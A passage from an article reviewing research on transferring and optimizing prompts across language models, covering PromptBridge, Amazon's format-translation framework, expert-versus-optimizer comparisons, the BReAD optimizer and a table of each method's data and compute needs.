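Conversion can also lower performance. In a programming system with four cooperating models, Wang and colleagues replaced only the planning model, switching from GPT-4o to Llama-3.1-70B. The system solved 92.1% of HumanEval with the old planning prompt and 87.2% with the converted one. Outside programming, the evidence is limited but positive. In the simpler version of TravelPlanner, where the model is given the travel information and only has to plan, o3 produced 13 acceptable plans out of 180 with the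 converted prompt and 6 with the transferred one.

### Changing only the format

In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues at Amazon (2026) take a more conservative approach. They divide a prompt into three parts: the meaning of the task, the structure of the output, and the conventions of the particular model, such as how it marks a system message. They keep the task's meaning fixed and search only over the other two parts.

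The program reads a description of the target model and tries up to 60 versions of those parts. It rejects any version whose output breaks the required format and scores the others by $J - \lambda \cdot \text{Risk}$, where $J$ is accuracy on a few labelled examples and $\text{Risk}$ penalizes format errors, policy violations and answers that change from run to run. The search uses only ten examples, so the choice between similar versions could easily depend on luck, but the team checks the chosen prompt on separate data. If the new prompt does worse than the last reliable one by more than a small margin, they keep the old one.

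The test task was to extract attributes such as colour or screen size from product listings in a dataset of 128,000 products. The scores are F1, which combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of correct values that the model extracts.

| Model (text input only) | Old prompt reused | Automatic translation | Prompt by a human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 75.1% | 76.5% | 76.6% |
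| Nova Pro | 74.8% | 76.3% | – |
| Nova Premier | 77.5% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.7% | 78.3% | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.9% | 77.5% | – |

With this much data, even half-point gains are larger than chance would produce, but they are small. The paper also reports gains of up to 2.9 points, but these come from comparing the old text prompt with a new one that also supplies product photographs, so the photographs may account for much of the improvement. On the two Claude models, the translated prompts roughly tripled the cost per product for a gain of about 0.6 points.

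These results suggest that the old prompt's description of the task already worked on other models. They don't show that meaning transfers better than format, because Venkataraman and colleagues didn't retune the description as well.

### Experts and optimizers

The same table is one of the few direct comparisons between expert-written and automatic prompts on a new model, and the two score nearly the same. The largest difference on text is about half a point, in favour of automation. Automation mainly saved labour. The team estimates that manual work took 60 person-days per model, compared with two days supervising the automatic search.

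Such comparisons can favour the optimizer because it learns from labelled examples. A task description rarely covers every decision the labellers made, such as whether a dress is "navy" or "blue", or when a missing attribute counts as not applicable. An optimizer can discover these conventions by trying different wordings and keeping those whose outputs match the labels, while an expert who works only from the description has to guess them.

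PromptBridge's experiments give an idea of how much such data can matter. On o3, prompts that GPT-5 rewrote without any data averaged 62.7% over the five programming benchmarks, while prompts that Wang and colleagues tuned with 50 questions from each benchmark averaged 69.8%. The overlap mentioned earlier between tuning and test questions probably inflates the second figure.

A fair comparison would give the expert the same labelled examples and number of test runs, then test both prompts on held-out questions. It should also include another dataset, because learning one group's labelling habits raises the score on that group's data by an amount that may disappear elsewhere.

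### Retuning an old prompt on a new model

Someone with labelled questions and access to the new model can run an optimizer again, but the old tuned prompt can be a poor starting point. Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt Optimization*, tuned prompts on GPT-3.5-turbo and moved them to GPT-4o. These prompts generally beat the default ones by 1.3% to 3.3% when used unchanged. But when the team ran a standard optimizer on GPT-4o, starting from the old tuned prompt often gave worse results than starting from the default, or no significant advantage.

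Their explanation is that optimizers use feedback only from errors. The first few corrections overwrite instructions that were already working, and the search then wastes rounds recovering them. Their optimizer, BReAD, also prompts a language model to identify which parts of the prompt led to right answers and should stay. To reduce noise, it collects six pieces of feedback on each batch of questions and has a language model summarize the points they share.

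When Davari and colleagues tuned and tested prompts on GPT-3.5-turbo alone, BReAD beat the optimizer it builds on by 3.5 to 11.2 points in all five tasks. (The paper gives these gains as relative improvements of 4.9% to 21.5%.) They report that BReAD also did better when prompts were moved to GPT-4o. Their results suggest running one search from the old prompt and another from the default, then comparing the winning prompts on held-out questions.

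### What each method needs

| Method | Labelled questions | Main cost | Uses the new model during tuning? | Kind of overfitting tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-CoT | none, but needs unlabelled questions from each dataset | about one solution per cluster | yes, the model writes its own exemplars | none |
| TextReg | 36 for tuning, plus a validation set | 174 calls to GPT-4o, plus the answers to score | no | benchmark and model, mostly together |
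| SPRIG | questions from 42 benchmarks | thousands of prompts, each scored on many benchmarks | no | benchmark, and separately model |
| PromptBridge | 54 sets of problems, none from the new task | tuning 54 prompts on each of two models | yes | model |
| Amazon's translation | a small sample from the task, plus validation data | up to 60 trials | yes | model |
| BReAD | training and validation questions from the task | up to 15 rounds, with six pieces of feedback per batch | yes | model |

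Some of these methods take so much computation that they are practical only on a large scale. PromptBridge's published settings allow up to 4,000 rewrites for each set of problems on each model. That could be worthwhile for a company with hundreds of prompts to move between the same two models, but not for someone with one prompt and enough labelled questions to retune it directly.

None of these tests used a model released in 2026.
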